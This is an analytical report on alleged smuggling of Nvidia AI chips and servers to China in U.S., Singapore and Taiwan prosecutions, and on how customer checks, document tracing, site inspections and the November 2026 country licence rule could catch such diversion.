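Despite its name, Janford Realtor never took part in a real estate transaction, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned and controlled the Tampa company. Prosecutors allege that Ho, Li, Jing Chen and Brian Raymond used it to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025 allegedly delivered 400 A100s. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The alleged customers were in China, and more than $3.89 million in wire transfers came from there.

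FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that Gregory Kehoe, the U.S. attorney in the case, publicly asked why a Tampa realty company was sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand. A supplier could have asked the same question after reading the name on the purchase order.

In this case, however, prosecutors allege that the supplier, Raymond, was part of the scheme and provided the chips through an Alabama electronics company for illegal export. If that is true, Janford's cover story did not deceive Raymond, and a longer questionnaire for Janford would have achieved nothing. The useful check would have been one step earlier, when Raymond's company bought the chips. The company was a licensed Nvidia distributor, so its own suppliers had no obvious reason to suspect that a Florida property company was involved. They could have discovered Janford by asking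 Raymond to name the final customers and checking the names. The Justice Department's announcement does not describe what, if anything, the suppliers asked.

Ho faces 18 counts, including nine of money laundering, while Raymond faces 12 and Li and Chen face four each. Axelbank reported that a Tampa man pleaded guilty. Ho and Chen lived in Tampa, Li in San Leandro, California, and Raymond, the supplier, in Huntsville, Alabama. The plea was therefore not Raymond's, and it does not prove that he knew where the chips were going.

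### The Atlanta case and the Thai companies

The defendants in the Atlanta case allegedly used other companies' names to order servers. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company, supposedly on behalf of a company in Thailand. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, English signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not destined for China or any other country under heightened controls. Prosecutors allege that English, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly intended to send the servers to buyers in China.

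The seller accepted the order, and in January 2024 English transferred more than $20 million in partial payment. That month, in an email thread about an upcoming compliance review, English asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that U.S. companies could not sell to businesses or end users headquartered there. It also said it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied.

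In early February the chip maker did its own review and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. The sale did not go through. In April English tried again, with an order for 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company and a signed certificate naming it as the end user. That deal failed too. By then the seller had good reason to distrust any certificate from English.

The Daily Signal, citing the 41-page complaint, reported that Nvidia and Super Micro had alerted federal law enforcement to the attempted smuggling. Those names fit the Justice Department's descriptions of the unnamed chip maker and hardware company. The charges came about two years after the orders failed.

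Nvidia told CRN that the complaint showed its due diligence "works well", which is fair for these two orders. But during the same months, Super Micro was selling H100s to ALX and accepting its declared end users. Public accounts do not explain the difference in scrutiny. One possible reason is that a $170 million order attracted a second review from the chip maker, though size cannot be the whole explanation because the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly obtained far more. Another is that English asked to copy a person with a China-based company into the emails, an elementary mistake that gave the seller one more reason to look further.

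### The messages about intent

Prosecutors have charged Zheng, Kelly and English with conspiracy, so they do not have to prove that any server left the United States. They still need evidence of what the three intended and whether they knew it was illegal. Much of that evidence comes from text messages, some in a group chat called "GPU Partnership".

In June 2023 Kelly told English in the chat that "they" needed more details about English's company, including its customers and revenue. Kelly mentioned a competitor with a good website, presentations and published earnings reports. English replied, "I'm not breaking my back. I fake these weeks ago." If English meant the company details, the message is a reason to give little weight to a polished website or accounts that the buyer supplies. The next month Zheng posted in the same chat about what the chips were worth in China.

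The most direct exchange came in March 2024, between the two failed orders, when Kelly sent Zheng a draft message to possible partners. The draft called China "a banned country for distribution", promised millions of dollars in profit per order, and invited recipients either to find customers or to act as a "pass through partner" for customers in China. Zheng answered 28 minutes later: "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA", and explained that the wording would draw the U.S. government's attention to an embargo violation. When Kelly said that other people already had similar information, Zheng replied that "no one can hold it as evidence against us".

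If the messages are authentic and complete, it will be hard for Kelly or Zheng to argue that they thought the sales were legal. The evidence about English is less direct, because the March exchange was between Kelly and Zheng. But English was in the chat where Zheng discussed Chinese prices, and had received the seller's warning about China before signing the second certificate. That warning makes the April order stronger evidence of willfulness than the October one.

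The three are presumed innocent. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reported in May that the government had until June to decide on formal charges. English's lawyer declined to comment, and Kelly did not respond to Gerut's request.

### Sugon, Nettrix and companies under new names

A buyer may also be a real business that exists because another company was put on the Entity List. BIS added Sugon, a Chinese maker of servers and supercomputers, to the list in June 2019. The New York Times reported in 2024 that former Sugon executives had then founded Nettrix, which became one of China's largest makers of AI servers. Until BIS added Nettrix to the list in March 2025, a seller that screened the name would have found no Entity List match.

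Nettrix made and sold servers, so it was not a front in the sense that Janford allegedly was, and starting a company after leaving a listed one is not an offence. But it is hard for a seller to tell whether the new company is a separate business or the old one continuing under another name. Shared premises, staff, patents or customers would be evidence of continuity. Hiring a few former employees would not be, since people often change jobs within an industry.

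A rule based on how much of a customer a listed company owns will also miss a successor company whose founders hold the shares themselves. This gap matters more for goods below the chip thresholds, which a seller may be free to send to an unlisted Chinese company, than for advanced chips sold directly to China, which need a licence whether or not the buyer is listed.

### What stricter customer checks can find

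Know-your-customer checks cover a customer's identity, ownership and business. Exporters already collect a company's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements, and some compare these with the local business registry. Avellar and Grunewald propose a more thorough procedure for high-risk sales. The exporter would obtain the details that belong in an end-user certificate and a list of the company's subsidiaries. It would also obtain the names of the company's directors, senior executives, major shareholders and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own it), and the size of each beneficial owner's share.

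The exporter would then screen those names against the Entity List and four other government lists, covering sanctions, denied export privileges, unverified companies and military end users. Commercial platforms can automate much of this by tracing links between companies in public filings. Finally, the exporter would attest that it had verified the ownership and resolved any red flags, and upload the form to an online system that BIS would have to build.

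In the prosecuted cases, the ownership search looks less useful than the simpler checks. Janford's ownership records would have led to Ho and Li, who both lived in the United States. Prosecutors have described ALX as Geng and Yang's company and have not identified a Chinese parent. The alleged ties to China were in the payments and the final customers, which a company registry does not record.

ALX's date of incorporation was a reason to ask questions, and a visit to its Singapore customer's address could have given a reason to stop the sale. Janford's line of business should have been enough to hold up any order. Avellar and Grunewald rate line-of-business checks as low in effectiveness because a sophisticated buyer can set up or acquire a front company in a suitable trade. That is true of a well-funded smuggler, who could afford to buy a small IT company if an order brings millions of dollars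 in profit, as Kelly's draft claimed. But the check takes a supplier only a few minutes, and the people behind Janford allegedly did not use a company in a suitable trade.

The enhanced procedure relies on documents and databases and has no separate step for contacting the end user. Such a step would have been sensible in the Atlanta case. A seller could call the Thai company on a number found independently, rather than the one on the certificate, and ask a senior officer whether the company had ordered $170 million worth of servers. The call should expose smugglers who have used the company's name without permission. But a company that is part of the scheme will confirm the order, so a confirmation is much weaker evidence than a denial.

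For a company like Nettrix, the executives' names are the most promising thing to search. They help only if the seller compares them with the names of people who used to run listed companies, and many databases may not keep that history. Avellar and Grunewald argue more broadly that a platform with incomplete or outdated data can miss people who hide behind complex corporate structures. A search may therefore find no match only because nobody has recorded the connection.

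### Auditing the seller's checks

These checks work only if the seller wants to know who the buyer is. Avellar and Grunewald therefore also propose independent audits of whether exporters have done their checks properly and not deliberately avoided information. Accredited auditors or screening platforms would file a standard report on each customer who bought more than a set number of controlled chips in 12 months. BIS's system would compare those reports with licences and shipment records, flag any that were missing or did not match, and pass the high-risk ones to a compliance officer. The accreditation scheme does not yet exist.

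Which customers get reported would depend largely on the threshold. ALX allegedly bought a little over 200 H100s from Super Micro in about a year, and Janford's completed exports came to 400 A100s in about four months. A threshold of 500 chips would have missed both. A low threshold would cover many ordinary customers, and whatever the level, a buyer could split an order among several companies. Avellar and Grunewald also acknowledge that exporters who want to avoid scrutiny could fail to report customers who exceed the threshold, which is why they want the automatic comparison with other records.

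Even that comparison would probably have missed Raymond's sales to Janford in the Tampa case, because they took place inside the United States and would not ordinarily have produced an export filing for BIS to match against a customer report. BIS would first have had a chance to notice Janford when it shipped the chips abroad. A property company with no report on its overseas customers would then have stood out, provided it described the goods honestly in its filing. An auditor with access to Raymond's sales ledger could have found Janford sooner.

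Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of both the enhanced checks and the audits as medium. They present the checks as a screen before export, not as a way to monitor a customer afterwards. A company can answer every question truthfully and, after delivery, receive an offer for its servers from a buyer in China.

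## Checking documents and shipments: forged papers, relabelled goods and transit countries

Shipping papers give a seller or an official a second way to check a buyer's claims. An AI server normally travels with an invoice, a packing list, an export filing and a bill of lading or air waybill, which is the carrier's record of the goods, sender and recipient. These documents should match one another, the contents of the boxes and the route the boxes take.

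Smugglers can falsify the description of the goods, the destination or both. In Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston investigation, shippers described AI chips as something else. In the Earthmade case, the packing list allegedly identified the chips correctly, but the declared destination was false. An officer can find a mislabelled chip by opening the box, but someone has to track servers beyond Kuala Lumpur to discover that they are going on to China.

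### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty over a scheme in which, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers, misstating both the goods and the recipients. Dennis reports that Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". The second label is more vague than false, since many H100s are sold inside servers. An official who saw it could have asked which chips the servers contained, but would have had no reason to ask about a shipment of "adapter modules".

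Nicholas Ganjei, the U.S. attorney whose office brought the case, described Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". A supplier that had asked for the company's accounts might have questioned how it could pay for such large orders.

The complaint against Fanyue Gong alleges that Gong's co-conspirators obtained Nvidia chips through intermediaries and straw purchasers, who buy in their own names for someone else, and falsely indicated that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. The chips went to several U.S. warehouses, where Gong's workers allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", a company that does not exist. The export papers allegedly described the contents as generic computer parts. The alleged conspirators then shipped the boxes, or tried to ship them, to Hong Kong and mainland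 China.

An officer who sees Nvidia's name on a box declared as "generic computer parts" has an obvious reason to look inside. Relabelling makes the box match the papers, so the officer has to examine the hardware or look up SANDKYAN and find no such manufacturer. Straw purchases make it harder to match the supplier's invoice to the export filing. The invoice shows Nvidia chips sold to an American customer, while the filing shows generic parts, possibly sent by a different company, with nothing obvious connecting the two.

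Prosecutors allege that Benlin Yuan helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company and agreed to tell them not to say that the goods were going to China. The company presumably wanted to confirm that the SANDKYAN boxes held real Nvidia chips. After U.S. authorities detained some of the goods, Yuan allegedly directed discussions about a story to get them released. He also allegedly took part in conversations about giving the authorities false information about the final customer. If these allegations are true, an explanation that first appears after a detention deserves little weight unless earlier records, such as the original order and the payments, support it.

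The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash across the whole investigation. This is a different figure from the more than $50 million that Hsu and Hao Global received in wire transfers from China. Subtracting the seizure total from the $160 million would not give the value of the chips that got through, because the total includes cash and may include goods from the Gong and Yuan part of the investigation.

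Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, and Hao Global faced a penalty of up to twice the gross gain, plus probation. If convicted, Gong could receive up to 10 years for conspiring to smuggle goods, and Yuan up to 20 years for conspiring to violate ECRA.

### Earthmade Computer

Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Greg Lui and others used his company, Earthmade Computer in City of Industry, California, to buy more than $300 million worth of servers with controlled chips and send them to China through Malaysia, Singapore and other countries. They allegedly gave U.S. manufacturers false documents naming end users and destinations that needed no licence. Lui faces three counts: conspiracy to violate the export laws, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money.

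MyNewsLA's *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) describes one transaction from the indictment. In January 2024 Lui allegedly sent a U.S. manufacturer a purchase order for 27 servers worth about $7.6 million, and arranged with a co-conspirator to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list indicated that the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. In March a co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

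The price works out at about $280,000 per server. If that was typical, $300 million would have paid for a little over 1,000 servers.

An officer who opened these boxes in Los Angeles would have found what the packing list described. The route would also have looked lawful, because shipments to Malaysia needed no licence at the time. According to the email, the servers had left for China within about two months of the order. A Malaysian official allegedly had that information in writing, while the manufacturer's records presumably still showed a permitted customer. U.S. prosecutors obtained an indictment two and a half years later.

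The payments to Earthmade were another clue. Between January and October 2024, it received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies that Kovar describes as shipping companies. A shipping company has little use for AI servers of its own, so payments that large would be a strong reason to ask who was really buying. But because the money went to Earthmade, the manufacturers would have seen this only if they had asked Earthmade who was paying.

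The Justice Department did not name the manufacturers. Kovar found that Earthmade's website offered a wide range of servers based on Super Micro hardware but only one Dell model. This product range is a lead, but it does not show which company received the false documents.

### Singapore: fraud on the server suppliers

Breaking U.S. export law is not itself a crime in Singapore. Prosecutors there have instead used fraud law, alleging that the accused lied to server suppliers about who would use the servers. The suppliers were Dell, Super Micro and Asus, according to ChinaTechNews's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026).

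Prosecutors first charged Aaron Woon Guo Jie, Alan Wei Zhaolun and Li Ming in February 2025, and Jenny Lim in April 2026. On 1 July 2026 police announced further charges of fraud and money laundering against Lim and Woon, and Wei was due to face more charges five days later. Li faced charges of fraud and fraudulent trading, and four companies faced charges that included fraud by false representation. None of the four people had entered a plea by then. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) put the assets seized at $56 million, presumably in Singapore dollars.

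On 13 November prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, bringing the total charged to five people and six companies. Police allege that the two companies obtained 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026).

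Shi faces 41 charges, the same as the number of transactions, so each charge may cover one transaction. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes the charges as consenting to money laundering by the two companies, while AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) also refers to consenting to fraud by false representation. If CNA's description is right, prosecutors appear to be treating the servers as the proceeds of an earlier fraud. A company further down the chain could then be liable for taking them even if it had no contact with Dell or Super Micro.

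A fraud charge also shifts the central issue to whether someone deceived the supplier about the end user. The end-user certificate can therefore be key evidence, and the court may not need to decide where the servers finally went. Chua reported that, according to preliminary investigations, servers from Dell and Super Micro, possibly containing Nvidia chips, went to Singapore companies and then to Malaysia. This does not show that they reached China, so the case is better evidence about false assurances than about PRC-linked diversion.

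### Taiwan: breach of trust and forgery

Taiwan's case became public on 20 May 2026, when the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office sent coast guard investigators to search 12 locations in Taipei, New Taipei, Taoyuan and Taichung. They seized 50 AI servers, along with phones, computers, account books, luxury cars and NT$9 million in cash or other funds, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong* (2026).

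On 24 August prosecutors indicted nine people, eight of them over the server exports. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) lists their jobs, which cover almost every stage of a sale. The eight were a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch, the chief executive of a distributor, a project manager at a data centre company, the head of a customs clearance firm, the head of a trading company, and the president of the buyer, Flying Tiger Technology. The person in charge of Flying Tiger was still wanted.

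Nvidia and Super Micro required buyers of these servers, which contained B300 chips, to be on an Nvidia whitelist, document the end user and end use, and agree not to resell them. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both companies had to inspect the site. Flying Tiger allegedly got onto the whitelist, though prosecutors have not disclosed how, and then ordered 130 servers, supposedly for a rented facility run by Chief Telecom. Prosecutors say the defendants knew Chief Telecom lacked the electricity and bandwidth to run that many. The Nvidia manager allegedly asked the company to approve the order anyway, claiming the required verification was complete.

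Nvidia's headquarters would have received a false end-user statement that its own employee appeared to confirm. A second employee reading the same file would probably have found it consistent. Someone outside the sales chain could have asked Chief Telecom's engineers how much power was available, although prosecutors have also indicted one of the company's project managers.

Flying Tiger received two of the 130 servers first, and the other 128 came in two batches of 64. Of the 74 that allegedly reached Chinese customers, 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Some defendants allegedly set up a company in Japan to receive the servers, and some created fake websites. The remaining 56 servers were also supposed to go to a company in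 Japan, but customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped them, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. The figure of 56 comes from August accounts and is higher than the 50 servers seized in May, perhaps because investigators found or counted six more later.

These servers were supposed to stay in Taiwan, so any export declaration for them, whatever the destination, contradicted the end-user statement. The Taipei Times does not identify the irregularities that customs noticed, but comparing Super Micro's sales records with Taiwan's export declarations could have exposed the earlier shipments as well, if the declarations described the servers accurately.

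Prosecutors charged the eight with breach of trust and forgery. Breach of trust means betraying the interests of an employer or someone else one is supposed to serve, so prosecutors are treating the companies as victims of their own staff. The ninth defendant, who ran an electronics company, allegedly issued four false invoices to hide that about NT$39 million had been moved out of the distributor. Prosecutors charged that defendant, the distributor's chief executive and one of the Super Micro managers with aggravated breach of trust under Taiwan's Securities and Exchange Act.

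Prosecutors are seeking the maximum five-year sentence for four of the nine, including the Nvidia manager. These are all accusations. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve them, and Super Micro said its cooperation had led to the arrests of its two former employees.

### Why the same places recur

The table counts alleged and attempted routes together. It leaves out the Super Micro server case, in which the servers allegedly passed through Taiwan to a buyer elsewhere in the region.

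| Place | Where it appears | Covered by the November 2026 country rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | ALX, Janford, Earthmade, and the Singapore fraud case | Yes |
| Singapore | ALX, Earthmade, and the Singapore fraud case | Yes |
| Thailand | Janford; declared destination in the Atlanta case | Yes |
| Indonesia | 50 servers in the Keelung case | Yes |
| Taiwan | Declared place of use in the Keelung case | No |
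| Japan | Eight servers in the Keelung case, and 56 stopped before export; a declared destination in the ALX case | No |
| Hong Kong | Operation Gatekeeper; eight servers in the Keelung case | Already treated as part of China |
| Brazil | None of these cases | Yes |

The simplest explanation for the use of Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand as transit countries is that, until November 2026, a seller could usually ship there without a licence, so a smuggler had to persuade only the seller, not a licensing officer. Orders from these countries were also plausible, because all three have real demand for AI servers. Singapore's government describes the country as "a trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*), and an honest multinational may well place its orders there and install the servers somewhere else. A seller who treats every such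 order as suspect will turn away a lot of legitimate business.

Taiwan offers buyers a different advantage because server makers and distributors have offices there. A buyer can arrange an order, a supposed installation and an onward shipment through people who know the trade and one another. In the Keelung case, the declared user was in Taiwan, and the alleged diversion began only after the sale.

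Transit also puts some of the evidence abroad, because the American export filing covers the journey to Kuala Lumpur, while a Malaysian forwarder and Malaysian customs hold the papers for the next leg. Goods in a free trade zone can wait for another flight without formally entering the local market. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reported that Malaysian customs officers inspected 72 server units in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026. The papers declared ordinary computer components, but the officers found AI chips worth 52.9 million ringgit, about $13 million. The seizure is good evidence that the goods were falsely described, but it is not by itself good evidence that the buyer was in China.

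These examples also reflect where officials looked. A customs service that inspects more shipments will tend to seize more, and a country may be absent from the prosecutions because it investigated less.

### The licence rule for five countries

The November 2026 licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil covers exports from the United States, reexports, and transfers within each country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) attributes the requirement to a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

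Anyone who ships under the rule's exemption for companies with a U.S. headquarters or ultimate parent must report the shipment. The rule also has a conditional 30-day clause for goods already on their way when it took effect, according to Morrison Foerster, so an arrival in Singapore without a licence during the first month was not necessarily a violation.

The exemption removes only the country-based licence requirement. The separate requirement for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies applies worldwide. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of computing capacity. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold just by spreading a customer's work over several buildings.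 The control exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

Data centres already above the threshold had 90 days to obtain a licence if they wanted to continue. The rule also covers an operator that takes on such customers after its chips arrive.

The rule also affects routes that start outside the United States. In the Keelung case, the leg from Taiwan to Indonesia would now need a licence unless the recipient qualified for the exemption. The country requirement would not apply to the leg from Taiwan to Japan, and smugglers may try that route more often. The rule also adds little protection against the method alleged in the Gong case. Exports to Hong Kong already needed a licence, and the conspirators allegedly avoided that requirement by declaring the chips as generic parts. They could do the same on a shipment to Malaysia.

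BIS has also put pressure on governments, saying it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status in the U.S. export control system. Singapore replied that it did not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the new measure with U.S. authorities. By late November Nvidia had reportedly stopped server shipments to all five countries except Brazil while it and its partners worked out how to comply, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026).

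### Tracing chips through the papers

Document tracing means following particular chips through every record of their sale and shipment. Avellar and Grunewald propose doing this for a random sample, because following every chip through the resale market would not be feasible. The checker, who could be the exporter, an accredited auditor or BIS, would first compare the purchase order, invoice, end-use statement and export filing with any licence to see whether the parties, quantities and destinations agree. The checker would then compare those papers with the carrier's tracking data, the waybill or bill of lading, and the records of the warehouse or data centre that received the goods. Software could do much of the comparison.

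Comparing documents with one another can catch careless diversion and ordinary mistakes. For example, an invoice may list 130 servers when the licence covers only 100, or a waybill may end at a freight forwarder's warehouse despite a claim that a data centre received the goods. In the Hao Global scheme, an auditor would have needed both the North Carolina supplier's invoices and Hao Global's export filings to ask why a company that bought H100s was shipping "adapter modules".

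Documents that agree with each other can all be false, because the same person may have written the purchase order, the end-user statement and the receiving log. A checker learns more from records made by people with no stake in the sale. The checker should get these directly, for example by taking tracking data from the carrier's system instead of accepting a printout from the buyer, because a buyer can forge a carrier's waybill as easily as its own invoice. Even outsiders can be part of a scheme. Taiwan's prosecutors have accused both a data centre employee and the head of a customs clearance firm.

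Receiving logs may also be missing or incomplete, because current U.S. record-keeping rules do not generally require inventory logs. An honest data centre may therefore have no complete list of its chips' serial numbers. If it does keep a log, each entry shows only that the chips arrived on a particular day, and they may have been moved since.

Avellar and Grunewald's method also leaves out indirect sales through distributors or resellers. They think it would work best for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. It would not fully cover most of the alleged schemes above, because the diversion began with a reseller or a later owner.

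A server maker can sometimes trace equipment back to the buyer after it turns up in the wrong place. In November 2026 the press reported on Chinese financing records that listed a GB300 NVL72, a rack holding 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, as security for a $14 million loan in Shanghai. Another record listed a GB200 server at the same site. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese server maker, said it had shipped racks to Malaysia under an export licence, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). The United States did not generally require a licence for Malaysia before 19 November, so the licence may have been Taiwanese. Gigabyte traced the equipment to a Malaysian customer but said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taiwan's Gigabyte tracks down banned Nvidia chips to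 Malaysian customer*.

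## Inspecting the site: the Super Micro server case

A seller that doubts the paperwork can send someone to inspect the servers. Super Micro did so in August 2025, as did the U.S. Commerce Department that December. Federal prosecutors in New York allege that both inspections took place at warehouses stocked with fake servers, after the real ones had left for China.

In March 2026, in *United States v. Liaw*, a grand jury indicted Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, along with Ruei-Tsang Chang of its Taiwan office and the broker Ting-Wei Sun. Each faced three counts of conspiracy: to violate ECRA, to smuggle goods from the United States and to defraud the United States. Sun has pleaded guilty. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and Chang is a fugitive. The claims about Liaw and Chang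 therefore remain allegations. The December 2026 superseding indictment also alleges that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed.

### The buyer in Southeast Asia

Prosecutors call the buyer "Company-1" and describe it as a pass-through. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly directed Company-1's executives to order servers from Super Micro as if Company-1 would use them. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records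 naming Company-1 as the end user to get the orders approved inside Super Micro.

The indictment names neither the manufacturer nor the buyer. Super Micro identified itself on the day the court unsealed the charges by listing the three defendants and their positions in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*. The evidence for the identity of the buyer, Company-1, is weaker. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported in May 2026 that the buyer was OBON Corp, a Bangkok company, and that Alibaba was among the final customers. Reuters (2026) could not immediately verify this or reach OBON. Alibaba denied any business relationship with OBON or Super Micro and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026).

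### From the first orders to the arrests

The scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment as summarised in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers over 2024 and 2025. The Wire China calculated that Company-1 accounted for one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned in that period.

Running $2.5 billion worth of servers would take roughly 90 megawatts before cooling. At the $280,000 per server that Earthmade allegedly paid, that sum would buy almost 9,000 servers, and one with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts. Servers with the newer B200 cost more and draw more power, so a mix of models would not change the total much. OBON announced in May 2024 that it would install Nvidia servers in what The Star calls a small data centre in Bangkok. If OBON was Company-1, that data centre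 could have run only a small fraction of the order.

Super Micro's compliance team noticed Company-1's growing purchases, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account based on the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to control access during audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough data centre capacity for the servers it was buying.

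A lease is easy to forge, but it names a landlord, which makes it easy to check. The compliance team could have looked up the building's owner independently, called to confirm the lease, and asked how much power the tenant had contracted for. Even a genuine lease mostly proves that the tenant has floor space, and a hall with room for 1,000 servers may have electricity for only 100. Public accounts of the case do not describe what the team did to verify the leases.

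In the largest known movement, the defendants allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth of U.S.-assembled servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They may have hurried because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May, and BIS abandoned it only that week.

In August 2025 Super Micro audited a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. The defendants had allegedly filled it with "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas of Super Micro's machines. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of them at the sites where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. EconoTimes mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers in its review of five prosecutions. This inspection was probably part of the Super Micro case, since the public accounts of the other four prosecutions do not describe a site visit.

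According to Quartz (2026), BIS ordered a freeze on all shipments to Company-1 within days of the audit that a defendant had steered to a sympathetic reviewer. The order was still in force when the grand jury returned its indictment. The steered audit was probably the August one, which would put the freeze about seven months before the charges.

In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer came to carry out an end-use check. To prepare, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies at a warehouse. They allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers, attached them to the dummies and their boxes, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro's packaging. Sun also allegedly made false statements to the officer during the visit. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations, and the Justice Department later published stills.

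Agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California on 19 March 2026.

### The two dollar figures

Press reports often conflate the $2.5 billion in sales to Company-1 with the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say reached China. Reuters, for example, reported in a story carried by AsiaOne that the defendants conspired to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology.

The servers diverted through Company-1 were probably worth between $510 million and $2.5 billion. The total cannot be much higher than $2.5 billion, because Company-1 could not divert Super Micro servers it had not bought, although their resale price in China could be higher. If the allegation is accurate, the total should be at least $510 million, and it is probably well above that, since that figure covers only a few weeks and excludes servers assembled outside the United States. Extending the rate from those three weeks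 across two years would greatly overstate the total, because prosecutors describe the spring shipments as part of a scheme that grew more brazen over time.

### What exposed the scheme

Prosecutors have not explained how they first learned of the diversion. The order of events suggests that the investigation began before the December inspection. BIS had apparently frozen Company-1's shipments by then, and an agency does not usually stop a customer's whole supply without some reason to suspect the customer. The Star reports that BIS played a central role in the investigation. Super Micro said on the day of the arrests that it had been cooperating, so investigators may have had its records for some time.

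It is also unclear whether the dummies fooled the Commerce officer. The Justice Department describes them as "an attempt to pass" the inspection but does not give the result. BIS kept the freeze in place afterwards, and an indictment followed three months later. The officer may have recognised the dummies or known about them before arriving.

The camera footage and the messages would be strong evidence in court, but an auditor inspecting the warehouse in August would not have had access to either. The defendants, Company-1's executives and the brokers allegedly used encrypted applications to discuss how many servers to order, where in China to send them, and how to hide this from Super Micro's compliance team.

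### The pleas and Super Micro's response

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to the three counts in the March indictment and a fourth, conspiracy to obstruct justice. The plea greatly strengthens the evidence that a diversion scheme existed and makes it hard to argue that the December warehouse was an innocent mix-up. It does not prove that Liaw directed the scheme or knew about the replicas.

Super Micro is not a defendant. It put Liaw and Chang on leave, ended its relationship with Sun, and said the alleged conduct broke its policies and circumvented its controls. Liaw later resigned from the board. Chief executive Charles Liang wrote to stakeholders that the company was "deeply saddened and shocked" and that the defendants had deceived it. The company also appointed an acting chief compliance officer.

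Two independent directors, Scott Angel and Tally Liu, opened an investigation into the alleged conduct and the company's trade compliance programme. They hired a law firm and a forensic accounting firm, which report directly to them, according to Fortune (2026). In August Super Micro said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, as Constantin reported. That statement does not cover anyone who had left by then, including Liaw.

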